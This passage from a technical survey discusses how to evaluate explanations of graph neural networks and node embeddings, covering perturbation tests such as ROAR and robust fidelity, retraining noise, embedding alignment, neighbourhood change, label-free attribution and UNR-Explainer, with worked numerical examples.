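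The control matches the number of edges but not their position. Suppose a test node has 5 neighbours, each with 20 further edges, for a total of 105 edges. A random 10% would include, on average, 0.5 of the node's own 5 edges. A gradient-based ranking will often put all 5 near the top, because a node's own features tend to affect its prediction strongly. Removing those 5 edges cuts the node off from the rest of the graph. Some of the ranking's advantage may therefore come from choosing nearby edges. A stricter control would remove random edges at the same distance from the test node.

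Guo and colleagues left out DeepWalk and node2vec because the classifier uses only the fixed vectors these methods produce, so masking an edge doesn't change the classifier's predictions without retraining.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model trained on intact graphs may behave unpredictably when a graph is missing a tenth of its edges. Its predictions could change because the missing edges were important, or because it wasn't trained on graphs like that one. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) identifies this as an underlying problem with tests that delete or insert parts of an input.

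*GInX-Eval* uses artificial graphs to demonstrate the problem. Each graph contained either house-shaped patterns or grids, and the model had to tell which. The experiment removed edges in the order given by each of three rankings: the planted ranking, which put the edges of the patterns first; its inverse, which put them last; and a random ranking. Removing edges in the inverse order should do little harm at first, because the houses and grids stay intact. Yet accuracy fell for all three rankings. A researcher who saw only the result for the inverse ranking could have concluded that it put important edges first.

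Random controls help with this because they also damage the graph, but they may not make it equally different from the training data. Removing ten edges around one node can leave a structure unlike anything in the training data, while removing ten scattered edges may leave a typical graph.

For embeddings, the problem depends on which parts the researcher retrains. An encoder such as GraphSAGE keeps its weights, so the altered graph may be unlike those it was trained on. DeepWalk learns new vectors from the altered graph, so they fit that graph. But if the researcher keeps the old downstream classifier, the new vectors may be unlike those the classifier was trained on.

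### Retraining after the perturbation

One answer is to retrain the model on perturbed data, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. The explanation method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
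2. The researcher replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. A new model with the same architecture learns from the altered training images.
4. The researcher measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

The original benchmark repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels removed. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new model could not get from the remaining pixels.

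*GInX-Eval* adapts the idea to graphs. It removes edges instead of pixels and fine-tunes the existing model on the altered graphs instead of training a new one from scratch. In the experiment with houses and grids, following the inverse ranking, which removes the uninformative edges first, no longer reduced accuracy after fine-tuning. The earlier drop had therefore come from the model's unfamiliarity with the altered graphs, which still contained the information needed to tell houses from grids.

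### A retrained model may use different information

The main objection to ROAR is that the explanation describes the original model, not the retrained one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges this, and also that accuracy may stay high because other features contain the same information as the removed ones.

Suppose features A and B are exact copies and the original model uses only A. A faithful explanation ranks A first. In ROAR, the researcher removes A and retrains, and the new model uses B and is just as accurate, so A wrongly appears unimportant. Removing A without retraining would change the predictions a great deal, correctly showing that the original model depends on A.

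Real data can contain a lot of redundancy. In a ROAR test on small photographs, from the 2021 study of predictive information in input features, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed using rankings from DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The three methods may have ranked the pixels badly, or they may have spread their choices across the image and left enough nearby pixels for the retrained model to recognise the object.

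That study also suggests that the pattern of the removed pixels matters. Two methods that produce smooth importance maps scored slightly better than the study's own method, InputIBA, but InputIBA performed similarly to them when the researchers smoothed its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking explanation methods by ROAR alone can be misleading. It finds that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation, and recommends also reporting other properties, including how much importance varies across the input. It leaves open how these biases would appear in graphs.

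ROAR also measures a different outcome from PC. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR tests which variables matter for a model's accuracy, not for a particular prediction. Accuracy, like a count of flipped labels, ignores changes in probability that leave the predicted label the same, whereas PC includes them.

For DeepWalk, how serious the objection is depends on what the explanation is meant to explain. Park and Neville's definition of importance already includes retraining, so such an explanation predicts what DeepWalk would learn from a different graph. But they also say they aim to score nodes given their positions in the final embedding. If the network has spare links between two clusters, DeepWalk may learn much the same arrangement without Ana's edges, even though her edges helped shape the original vectors. PC would then be low for an explanation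 that correctly describes how the original embedding arose.

### Removing a random share of the edges

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes a way to reduce unfamiliarity without retraining. It points out that methods such as ROAR need access to a model's internal parameters, so they can't be used on models that researchers can only query. It also argues that these methods are hard to adapt from images to graphs, although *GInX-Eval* adapts one of them.

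Robust fidelity makes smaller changes to the graph than ordinary fidelity does. Ordinary fidelity-plus removes all the edges named in the explanation at once. The robust version removes a random share of them and averages the fall in the predicted probability over repeated samples. If an explanation names 10 of a graph's 40 edges, a share of 10% means removing about one edge per sample, which leaves about 39 edges instead of 30. Robust fidelity-minus keeps all the named edges and a random share of the others, so the model isn't run on only a small fragment of the graph.

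However, removing small random samples of edges can miss edges that substitute for each other. Suppose a prediction falls by 0.5 only if two particular edges are both missing. Removing all the named edges produces the full fall. If each edge has an independent 10% chance of removal, both are missing in only 1% of samples, and the average fall is 0.005. With a 50% chance, it is 0.125. Removing a larger share therefore makes the test more sensitive to such combinations, but it again produces unfamiliar graphs.

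Park and Neville's rewiring also uses a random sample, since it replaces half of each node's edges to other clusters. Averaging over many samples would show how much PC depends on which half is replaced. But DeepWalk must be retrained for each sample, so robust fidelity loses its main practical advantage.

### Approaches from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods try to avoid unfamiliar graphs when generating explanations, before evaluation. Many explanation methods give edges fractional weights while searching for the important ones, although the model has learned only from graphs where an edge is either present or absent. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this introduces artificial evidence. Its method, STORE, trains a substitute model that can handle fractional weights. Other methods it describes build artificial graphs similar to the training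 data. A substitute may produce better explanations, but like the retrained model in ROAR, it could rely on different edges from the original model.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use explanations to train new models instead of removing what the explanations name. During training, they penalise a model for being sensitive to nodes that the explanation marks as irrelevant. They then test it on graphs that differ systematically from the training graphs, for example molecules in a different weight range. The explanation-generalization score (EGS) is

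EGS = (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%,

where the ordinary model has the same architecture but no guidance. If guidance raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66, EGS is 10%. All the test graphs are intact, so nothing in the score depends on how a model reacts to missing edges.

The experiments involved 11,200 trained models, with two artificial and two molecular datasets, four types of graph neural network and eight explanation methods. Zhang and colleagues first used the correct explanations, which came from planted patterns or expert annotations. In their main results for GAT, all 32 scores were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each score is the highest of three, one for each group of graphs the model had not trained on. If guidance had no effect and the three scores varied independently around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times out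 of eight. It would still be unlikely for all 32 to be positive, but taking the highest of three probably makes the scores too high. With another network, GIN, correct explanations lowered accuracy in two of the four groups in one molecular dataset.

The explanation methods generally scored lower than the correct explanations. On the artificial dataset with planted triangles, many scored zero, mainly because of how the experiment processed their output. The experiment reduced each method's explanations to the most common connected pattern of at least three nodes, which was often a path of three. Such paths occur throughout the graphs, so the procedure marked every node as relevant and left nothing to penalise. The guided model was then identical to the ordinary one, so the zero gave no information about the original explanation.

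Zhang and colleagues designed EGS to test whether an explanation identifies the real causes of a label, which should remain useful when the data change. This differs from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes the model correctly. Suppose a model has learned to recognise toxic molecules by their weight because the toxic ones in its training data happened to be heavy. A faithful explanation would point to the parts of a molecule that add weight. Guiding a new model towards those parts would probably make it less accurate on lighter molecules, so the explanation would get a low score even though it describes the original model correctly.

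## How far predictions move when nothing is perturbed

Prediction change (PC) compares predictions from two trained embeddings. With DeepWalk or LINE, these predictions would differ even if the graph stayed the same, because training depends on random numbers. Retraining noise is the difference in embeddings or predictions between two training runs of the same model on unchanged data. A PC of 0.27 could be almost entirely retraining noise or almost entirely an effect of the perturbation.

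### Where the randomness comes from

A second run of DeepWalk has different starting vectors and different walks. Node2vec also uses negative sampling, in which each training step pulls together the vectors of two nodes from the same walk and pushes one of them away from the vectors of a few randomly drawn nodes. LINE draws both its edges and its negative samples at random. In *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020) count LINE's preprocessing as another source of randomness because it makes the graph denser before training.

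Many programs also train on several processor threads at once that all update the same table. The order of the updates varies, so two runs can differ even with the same seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). The result also depends on when training stops. Park and Neville note that nodes' absolute positions never settle during training, although their positions relative to each other do.

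GraphSAGE can produce different vectors when it is rerun, even without retraining, because each run may sample different neighbours. HOPE's embeddings, by contrast, are almost identical from run to run. HOPE factorises a matrix of similarities between nodes, and its only random step is choosing the starting point of an approximation that usually converges well.

Using the same seed before and after the perturbation doesn't remove the noise. If the program uses one thread, an unperturbed rerun with the same seed gives exactly the same embedding and a PC of zero. But once the researcher rewires some edges, the first walk to reach a changed node may take a different route, and later random numbers then apply to different choices. The perturbed run therefore differs from the original much as a run with a new seed would. Because the PC of zero understates this noise, unperturbed reruns need new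 seeds.

### Rotations and real changes

Some differences between runs are only rotations, which can change an old classifier's predictions without changing any distances between nodes. Suppose Ana's vector is (2, 0) and Ben's is (−2, 0). A classifier has learned to convert the first coordinate, x, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for the first of two classes. The table shows the results of applying this classifier to three other embeddings.

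| Embedding | Ana | Ben | Distance between them | Probabilities for Ana and Ben | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 0.88 and 0.12 | – |
| Quarter turn | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Half turn | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 1.52 |
| Ben moves closer | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 3 | 0.88 and 0.27 | 0.15 |

The two rotations have by far the highest scores, although only the last embedding has a different geometry. A researcher who applied the old classifier directly to a retrained DeepWalk embedding could therefore get a high PC for any explanation, even a random one.

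Even a change in distances doesn't always mean that the model has learned something different about the graph. DeepWalk has a second table of vectors, which it uses to predict the path to each node in its binary tree. The model's predictions depend only on inner products between vectors from the two tables. For example, (2, 1) in the first table and (1, 3) in the second have an inner product of 5. If every first coordinate doubles in the first table and halves in the second, the vectors become (4, 1) and (0.5, 3), and their inner product is still 2 + 3 = 5. The predictions stay the same, but the distances within the first table change, and no rotation can restore them.

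### Aligning the embeddings or retraining the classifier

One remedy is to rotate the new embedding to match the old one as closely as possible before applying the old classifier. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If W is the original embedding and W′ the new one, with one row per node, the best rotation is

Q* = argmin ‖W′Q − W‖_F, subject to QᵀQ = I.

‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the condition QᵀQ = I restricts Q to rotations and reflections. The solution is Q* = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition W′ᵀW = UΣVᵀ. Suppose a new run puts Ana at (0, 2) and Ben at (0, −1). Alignment moves them to (2, 0) and (−1, 0), and PC is 0.15, as in the last row of the table. Without alignment, PC would be 0.76.

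Alignment uses a single rotation for the whole table, so it can't remove differences that vary from node to node. Schumacher and colleagues measured the angle between each node's vectors in two runs after alignment. It was usually about 26 to 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8 to 0.9) for LINE, node2vec and SDNE, which uses a neural network to compress the graph.

Alignment can also spread the effect of a perturbation to nodes that the perturbation didn't move. Suppose an embedding has two clusters of equal size, equally far from the origin, and rewiring turns one of them by 40 degrees. The best single rotation turns both clusters back by 20 degrees, which leaves each one 20 degrees from its original position. The old classifier may then change its predictions for both.

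The other remedy is to train a new classifier on the new embedding, using the same labelled nodes. With an ordinary logistic regression, a pure rotation has no effect on the predictions, because the learned weights rotate with the vectors. A rotation can still change the predictions of a decision tree, because the tree splits the data on one coordinate at a time and a rotation changes what each coordinate contains.

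A new classifier can add noise. Neural networks start from random weights, so training one twice on the same vectors may give different predictions. A new classifier can also hide real changes, much as the retrained model in ROAR can use different pixels. If everyone in Ben's class moves from (−2, 0) to (−1, 0), a new classifier can shift its boundary and give Ben nearly the same probability as before. PC would be close to zero even though the classes are closer together.

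Alignment is therefore better for measuring how far the nodes moved according to a fixed classifier, while retraining is better for measuring how the final predictions would change if someone repeated the whole process on the altered graph.

Park and Neville don't mention alignment, and their definition of PC allows either one classifier or two. If they applied one classifier to unaligned embeddings, rotation could account for much of the scores and some of the large gap between LINE and DeepWalk. They also don't report a PC for unperturbed reruns, so it is unclear how much of any score is noise.

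### Stable accuracy, unstable predictions

Schumacher and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on how large this noise might be, because they used the same Wikipedia and BlogCatalog networks as Park and Neville. They trained LINE, node2vec, HOPE, SDNE and GraphSAGE 30 times on each graph, using different random seeds and giving each vector 128 coordinates. They used the vectors to train four kinds of classifier: AdaBoost (which combines many simple classifiers), decision trees, random forests and neural networks with one hidden layer.

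Accuracy, measured by micro-F1, barely varied between runs, except for neural networks on the Wikipedia network, the combination that Park and Neville used. Predictions for individual nodes were much less stable. The stable core, the share of test nodes that receive the same prediction in every run, was below 5% with AdaBoost for LINE and node2vec on both Wikipedia and BlogCatalog. It was also very small for neural networks on Wikipedia.

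The researchers also trained each classifier ten times on the same embedding to find out whether the embeddings or the classifiers caused the instability. AdaBoost gave almost the same predictions every time, so its instability came from the embeddings. For random forests, most of the instability came from the classifier itself. AdaBoost's instability may partly reflect rotation of the embeddings, because it usually combines very small decision trees that each use a single coordinate.

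The stable core shrinks as runs are added, so it can overstate the noise in a single comparison. Suppose each node has a usual prediction, and each run has a 10% chance of departing from it. Two runs then agree on at least 81% of nodes, but all 30 runs give the usual prediction for only 0.9^30, or about 4%. PC compares one embedding with another, so agreement between pairs of runs is more relevant.

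Accuracy can stay the same across runs even when individual predictions change, because the changes can offset each other. If one run classifies Ana correctly and Ben incorrectly, and the next does the reverse, accuracy doesn't change but PC can be large. Equal accuracy across runs therefore doesn't show that PC has little noise.

Park and Neville tested only the 40% of nodes with the highest degrees, but this is unlikely to have reduced the noise much. Schumacher and colleagues found that central nodes didn't have more stable vectors in node2vec or LINE, whether they measured centrality by degree, PageRank or two other scores. They had expected more stability in node2vec because its random walks visit central nodes more often.

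### How noise varies with the number of coordinates

In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski and colleagues (2020) found that predictions became more stable as word vectors grew longer, until the vectors had between 200 and 400 coordinates. This description relies on a summary in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* by Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), who asked whether the same was true of graphs.

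They tested node2vec, GraphSAGE and three other methods on seven real graphs, using vectors with 4 to 4,096 coordinates. For each combination, they normally trained 30 embeddings that differed only in seed, and compared all 435 pairs. They trained a new classifier on each embedding instead of aligning the embeddings. The main results are for logistic regression. For the graphs with labelled nodes, one measure was disagreement, the share of test nodes whose predicted label differs between two runs.

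Node2vec's predictions generally became more stable as the number of coordinates increased, often even after accuracy had levelled off. GraphSAGE's predictions often became less stable at high dimensions. The same explanation could get a higher PC for a short node2vec embedding than for a long one because the short embedding is noisier.

Schumacher and colleagues present node2vec's disagreement on Wikipedia and BlogCatalog as curves without printing the rates. They do print some rates for GraphSAGE and for DGI, another graph neural network trained without labels. These are for a different Wikipedia network from Park and Neville's, with 2,405 articles and 17 classes. The table also includes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ. If p and p′ are a node's probabilities in two runs and m is their average, then

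JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ p′ ln(p′/m),

where the sums run over the classes. The study averages this over the test nodes. The last column is not from the study. It uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the average PC can be no higher than √(8 × JSD), and allows for rounding in the printed JSD.

| Method and number of coordinates | Accuracy | Disagreement | JSD | Highest possible PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
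| DGI, 4 | 0.273 | 0.655 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| GraphSAGE, 2,048 | 0.602 | 0.372 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| GraphSAGE, 4,096 | 0.204 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

For DGI with four coordinates, nearly two-thirds of the predicted labels differed between runs, yet PC between unperturbed runs would have been at most 0.11 on its scale of 0 to 2. This can happen when several classes have nearly equal probabilities, because tiny changes can then alter which class is most likely. In such cases, the share of flipped labels is a much noisier measure than PC.

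However, noise can matter even when JSD is low. JSD was commonly between 0.0001 and 0.01 across the study's main results, so by the same inequality, the upper limit on PC ranges from 0.03 to 0.28. For example, if a node's probability of belonging to one of two classes rises from 0.45 to 0.55, JSD is only 0.005, but the node adds 0.2 to the sum in PC. An explanation whose perturbation has a small real effect could easily produce a change that large.

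These figures don't apply directly to Park and Neville's scores, because their graphs allow several labels per node and they used a neural network. When the 2026 study repeated its tests with neural networks, predictions from high-dimensional embeddings were sometimes less stable than with logistic regression.

Noise can be low even when the classifier performs poorly. When Schumacher and colleagues chose GraphSAGE's settings specifically for 4,096 coordinates, disagreement fell from 0.300 to 0.042, but accuracy also fell, from 0.204 to 0.164. The classifier gave nearly equal probabilities to all the classes, and the most common class came first by a tiny margin for at least 95% of the nodes. PC would be low for almost any explanation of such an embedding, because the classifier hardly uses the vectors.

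### Subtracting the noise

To correct PC for noise, a researcher can train the model several times on the perturbed graph and several times, with new seeds, on the original graph. If W is the original embedding, W′_1 to W′_m are the perturbed runs and W_1 to W_k are the unperturbed reruns, then

corrected PC = (1/m) Σ PC(W, W′_j) − (1/k) Σ PC(W, W_j).

Both averages must correct for rotation in the same way. If the perturbation replaces a random half of a node's edges, each perturbed run should also choose a new half at random.

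An approximate 95% confidence interval is

corrected PC ± t × √(s′²/m + s²/k),

where s′ and s are the standard deviations of the perturbed and unperturbed scores, and t is the critical value from Welch's t-test, which allows the two to differ.

Take an invented example with ten perturbed runs and ten unperturbed reruns:

| Runs | Mean PC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 0.27 | 0.03 |
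| Unperturbed | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Difference | 0.05 | – |

The noise level of 0.22 accounts for about four-fifths of the original score of 0.27, leaving a difference of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is √(0.03²/10 + 0.02²/10) = 0.011 and the critical t value is about 2.1, so the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07. The perturbation probably had an effect, but one much smaller than 0.27. With only three runs of each kind and the same means and standard deviations, the interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.11, so the effect could be zero.

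If another explanation of the same embedding has a PC of 0.32, subtracting the noise level of 0.22 from both PCs gives corrected scores of 0.05 for the first explanation and 0.10 for the second. The order stays the same, but the second explanation now has twice the effect of the first instead of about 1.2 times. The order can change when the explanations concern different models, because their noise levels can differ. For example, an explanation with a PC of 0.40 on a model with a noise level of 0.38 has a corrected score of only 0.02.

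The interval takes the original embedding W as given. If W is unusual, both averages may be too high, so the calculation is worth repeating with another run in place of W. Comparing 30 runs with one another gives 435 pairs, but these provide less evidence than 435 independent pairs would, because each run appears in 29 of them. To estimate the uncertainty from all the pairs, the researcher should resample whole runs instead of individual pairs. Resampling can pick the same run twice, and two copies of a run agree perfectly. Schumacher and colleagues left the stable core out of a similar analysis because such copies would have inflated it.

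The reruns are practical for many graphs. DeepWalk takes about 160 seconds per run on Park and Neville's Wikipedia network, so 20 runs take less than an hour. One set of unperturbed reruns can be used for every explanation of the same embedding.

### Why the correction is only approximate

The effects of noise and perturbation don't add up, because PC uses absolute changes. Suppose a perturbation raises a node's probability for one class by 0.1, while noise raises or lowers it by 0.2 with equal chance. The measured change is then 0.3 or 0.1, which averages 0.2. Noise alone also averages 0.2, so subtracting it from the measured change leaves zero, even though the perturbation had an effect.

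This error always goes in the same direction if the noise averages out to zero and has the same distribution on both graphs. The real shift in the average probabilities is then at least the corrected score and at most the uncorrected score. In the invented example, it would lie between 0.05 and 0.27, apart from sampling error.

But the noise may differ between the two graphs. If rewiring removes most of the edges between two clusters, the model has less information about where to place them relative to each other, so their positions could vary more from run to run. The corrected PC would then be above zero even if the average predictions hadn't changed. To check for this, the researcher can compare the perturbed runs with one another. If their average PC is 0.24, compared with 0.22 for pairs of unperturbed runs, one option is to subtract the average of the two, which gives a corrected score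 of 0.27 − 0.23 = 0.04.

Another approach is to average each node's probabilities over the runs before computing PC. Ten independent runs on each graph would reduce the noise level from 0.22 to about 0.07, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs. However, the score would then describe the average prediction over many embeddings, while someone who trains DeepWalk only once gets the full noise of a single run.

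## Measuring change in the embedding instead of the classifier

Even without retraining noise, prediction change (PC) can miss large changes in an embedding, because a classifier uses only the part of the embedding that helps it predict its labels. Suppose a classifier converts a vector's first coordinate, x, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for the first of two classes. Its decision boundary is the vertical line x = 0. A perturbation then moves two nodes:

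| Node | Before | After | Distance moved | Probability of first class | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | (1, 10) | 10 | 0.731, then 0.731 | Same |
| Ben | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.525, then 0.475 | Flips |

Ana's embedding moves 50 times as far as Ben's, but it moves along the classifier's boundary and adds nothing to PC. Ben's embedding crosses the boundary, which flips his label and adds 0.10 to the sum in PC.

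The more coordinates an embedding has, the more directions a classifier can ignore. A two-class logistic regression depends on only one direction in the embedding, and a multinomial one with c classes depends on at most c − 1. If a multinomial logistic regression sorts the papers in the Cora citation network into seven topics using vectors with 64 coordinates, it depends on at most six directions, so a paper's vector can move in at least 58 other independent directions without affecting the predictions. A classifier with different labels might depend on those directions.

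### Counting replaced neighbours

Neighbourhood change needs no labels. Park and Neville define it as the average share of each node's m nearest neighbours in the embedding that a perturbation replaces:

neighbourhood change = (1/N) Σ_i (1 − |A_i ∩ B_i| / m).

Here N is the number of nodes, and A_i and B_i are the sets of node i's m nearest neighbours before and after the perturbation. Suppose m is 5 and Ana's nearest neighbours are Ben, Cleo, Dev, Eva and Finn before the perturbation, and Ben, Dev, Finn, Gus and Hana after it. Three of the five remain, so Ana's score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If two of the other nine nodes in the graph score 0.2 each and the rest score 0, then the neighbourhood change is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/10 = 0.08.

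Rotating the embedding doesn't change which nodes are closest, so the measure needs no alignment. It still includes retraining noise, which a researcher can estimate from unperturbed reruns, as with PC.

Counting neighbours also discards information about distance. If Ana's fifth neighbour is at distance 1.00 and her sixth at 1.01, a tiny movement can swap them and raise her score by 0.2. But if all her neighbours move twice as far away but remain her nearest, her score stays at zero. For a one-layer GraphSAGE model, Kang and colleagues derive an upper bound on a node's neighbourhood change from how far the node and its neighbours move. The derivation treats the share of replaced neighbours as proportional to the change in distances, so the bound fails when two distances are nearly tied.

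Whole clusters can also move without any node losing a neighbour, so neighbourhood change could be zero if each cluster keeps its internal arrangement. This matters for bridgeness, because Park and Neville expect rewiring a bridge node to shift clusters relative to one another. They also object that the measure's result depends on m and that differences in degree can distort it. Their theorems therefore do not cover neighbourhood change and use distances between all pairs of nodes, which take longer to compute.

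### Measuring how far a vector moves

The simplest measure for a single item is the distance between its vectors before and after a perturbation. If f is the encoder, x the original input and x′ the input with some features masked, then

vector shift = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

Unlike PC, the embedding shift includes movement in every direction, but it depends on the scale of the embedding. Doubling every coordinate doubles the shift without changing any item's neighbours, so comparing two models requires dividing by something like the average distance between items. Retraining the model can also rotate the embedding, which can produce a large shift unless the old and new embeddings are aligned.

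The measured change also depends on the distance measure. If masking changes a vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance between them is 5, but their cosine similarity is 1 because the direction hasn't changed. Cosine similarity is suitable if the application compares only the directions of embeddings, as many search systems do.

### Label-free explainability

Crabbé and van der Schaar use vector shift to test their feature-importance explanations. For an item x and any altered input x̃, these explanations divide the following inner product among the features:

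g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩.

Integrated Gradients is one way to measure change in the embedding. It adds up each feature's effect as the input moves from a baseline to x. The scores don't change when the embedding rotates. If a method's scores add up to the output minus a baseline value, its label-free scores add up to the squared length of f(x), minus a baseline value.

Two small encoders show how this works and where it can fail. Each takes three features, a, b and c. Masking sets a feature to zero, and the scores come from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

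| Encoder and item | Measure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b + c), item (3, 1, 2) | Label-free score | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| | Vector shift when masked | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (a, b − c), item (1, 5, 5) | Label-free score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Vector shift when masked | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The first item's vector is (3, 3). Its scores add up to the vector's squared length, 18, and rank the features in the same order as the shifts. The second item's vector is (1, 0), and masking b moves it to (1, −5). This shift is at a right angle to the original vector, so the inner product is still 1 and b gets a score of zero, even though masking b moves the vector five times as far as masking a. The inner product misses shifts at a right angle to the original vector, just as the classifier misses shifts at a right angle to its weights.

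Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three encoders. Two came from autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input. One of these was trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other on heartbeat recordings (ECG5000). The third was SimCLR, which learns to give altered versions of the same photograph similar vectors, trained on CIFAR-10. For each test item, they masked the highest-scoring pixels or time steps and measured how far the vector moved, then averaged this distance over the test set. They repeated this with several different numbers of masked features and compared the results with those from masking random features.

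The shift rose steeply over the first few masked features and then more slowly. It was significantly larger than the shift from masking random features, and Integrated Gradients produced the largest shifts for all three encoders. The test is informative because the methods attribute an inner product but the researchers measure a distance, so a method that often made the mistake in the second example would do badly. But random masking may be easy to beat on the digits. If the replacement value is black, masking most randomly chosen pixels changes nothing because they are already black.

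Masking the important features tests whether they are necessary. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to find a small part of an image that is sufficient, meaning that the encoder's vector for this part alone should be close to its vector for the whole image.

Møller and colleagues also report that label-free explainability did worse than alternatives in an earlier comparison by Wickstrøm and co-authors. One measure in that comparison was the share of top-ranked pixels that fall within areas people marked as important. This measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since an encoder may well depend on the background.

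### Other ways to explain a vector without labels

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address the same problem in other ways. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026) uses SHAP to attribute each coordinate separately, which shows how each feature of a network device or connection affects its position on a low-dimensional map. *MEDALLION* (2026) trains an encoder to reproduce an existing embedding, attributes each coordinate to the input features, and sums the absolute attributions for each feature. This substitute encoder could depend on different features from the original model.

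Adding absolute values counts contributions that the inner product misses. In the second example above, b contributes 0 to the first coordinate and 5 to the second, for a total of 5. But the totals change under rotation. Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) and another (0.6, 0.6), for totals of 1 and 1.2. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the contributions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.85), and the totals are 1.41 and 0.85, which reverses the ranking. The lengths of the contribution vectors are 1 and 0.85 both before and after the rotation.

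Explaining coordinates one at a time may not help even when a model's designers intend each coordinate to have its own meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined 120 such models on each of two image datasets. The pixels important for each coordinate were hard to interpret, and stronger training pressure to separate the meanings did not reliably make the coordinates depend on different pixels. As the pressure increased, the overlap between coordinates' important pixels fell slightly on one dataset (Spearman's rho of −0.15) and rose on the other (0.43).

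*Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (Daza, Chu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the cosine similarity between two nodes' vectors to the edges of the graph. This suits a user who wants to know why a search returned an item. Daza, Chu and colleagues found that selecting edges by gradient-based scores raised or lowered the similarity predictably, while explanations based on mutual information did not have predictable effects.

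In *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2025) explain vectors by influential training examples instead of features. In census data, they found that a model trained without labels used demographic proxies for income. A researcher who tested only a classifier for some other label might have missed this.

### How UNR-Explainer searches for an explanation

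UNR-Explainer, the method that Kang and colleagues introduce, looks for a small set of edges whose removal replaces a node's nearest neighbours. It works with encoders such as GraphSAGE. For a target node, it:

1. starts at the node and adds edges one at a time, favouring choices that have led to high scores or that it has seldom tried
2. sometimes returns to the target node and takes a different route, so that the explanation includes more of the node's immediate surroundings
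3. removes or weakens the chosen edges, reruns the encoder and records the share of the target's five nearest neighbours that have been replaced
4. repeats this until it replaces all five, or up to 1,000 times
5. returns the smallest set of edges among those with the highest score.

The score in step 3 is the neighbourhood change for one node instead of an average over the graph. On Cora, the search took 4.63 seconds per node, compared with 8.11 seconds without the returns in step 2.

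In a network of NeurIPS co-authors, Caglar Gulcehre began in the same cluster as Yoshua Bengio, whose papers are mainly about deep learning. Removing the edges in the explanation moved him to the cluster of Nicolas Heess, who works mainly on reinforcement learning. Those edges had therefore kept Gulcehre near the deep-learning researchers.

### Large neighbourhood change, small change in link prediction

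Kang and colleagues compared UNR-Explainer with seven other ways of choosing edges on three citation networks. The simplest chose one or two of the target node's edges at random. They also tested the effect on link prediction by predicting that each node links to its five nearest neighbours. They describe their measure of this effect, the probability of necessity (PN), as the change in Hit@5, which records whether correct links appear among the five predictions. The table gives neighbourhood change (NC) and PN.

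| Explanation | Cora NC | Cora PN | CiteSeer NC | CiteSeer PN | PubMed NC | PubMed PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random edge | 0.465 | 0.006 | 0.551 | 0.020 | 0.623 | 0.000 |
| Two random edges | 0.659 | 0.021 | 0.714 | 0.035 | 0.724 | 0.000 |
| Nearest neighbours in embedding | 0.593 | 0.019 | 0.609 | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Random walk | 0.544 | 0.019 | 0.643 | 0.024 | 0.631 | 0.027 |
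| Random walk with restarts | 0.614 | 0.019 | 0.696 | 0.029 | 0.662 | 0.029 |
| Taxonomy induction | 0.548 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| TAGE | 0.482 | 0.016 | 0.487 | 0.031 | 0.268 | 0.012 |
| UNR-Explainer | 0.960 | 0.051 | 0.910 | 0.054 | 0.903 | 0.034 |

On Cora, UNR-Explainer's explanations replaced 96% of nearest neighbours but changed link prediction by only 0.051 on the PN measure. Part of this gap comes from the difference in scale. Link-prediction accuracy was 0.570 before the perturbation, so if PN is the fall in accuracy, its maximum was 0.570, and 0.051 is about 9% of that.

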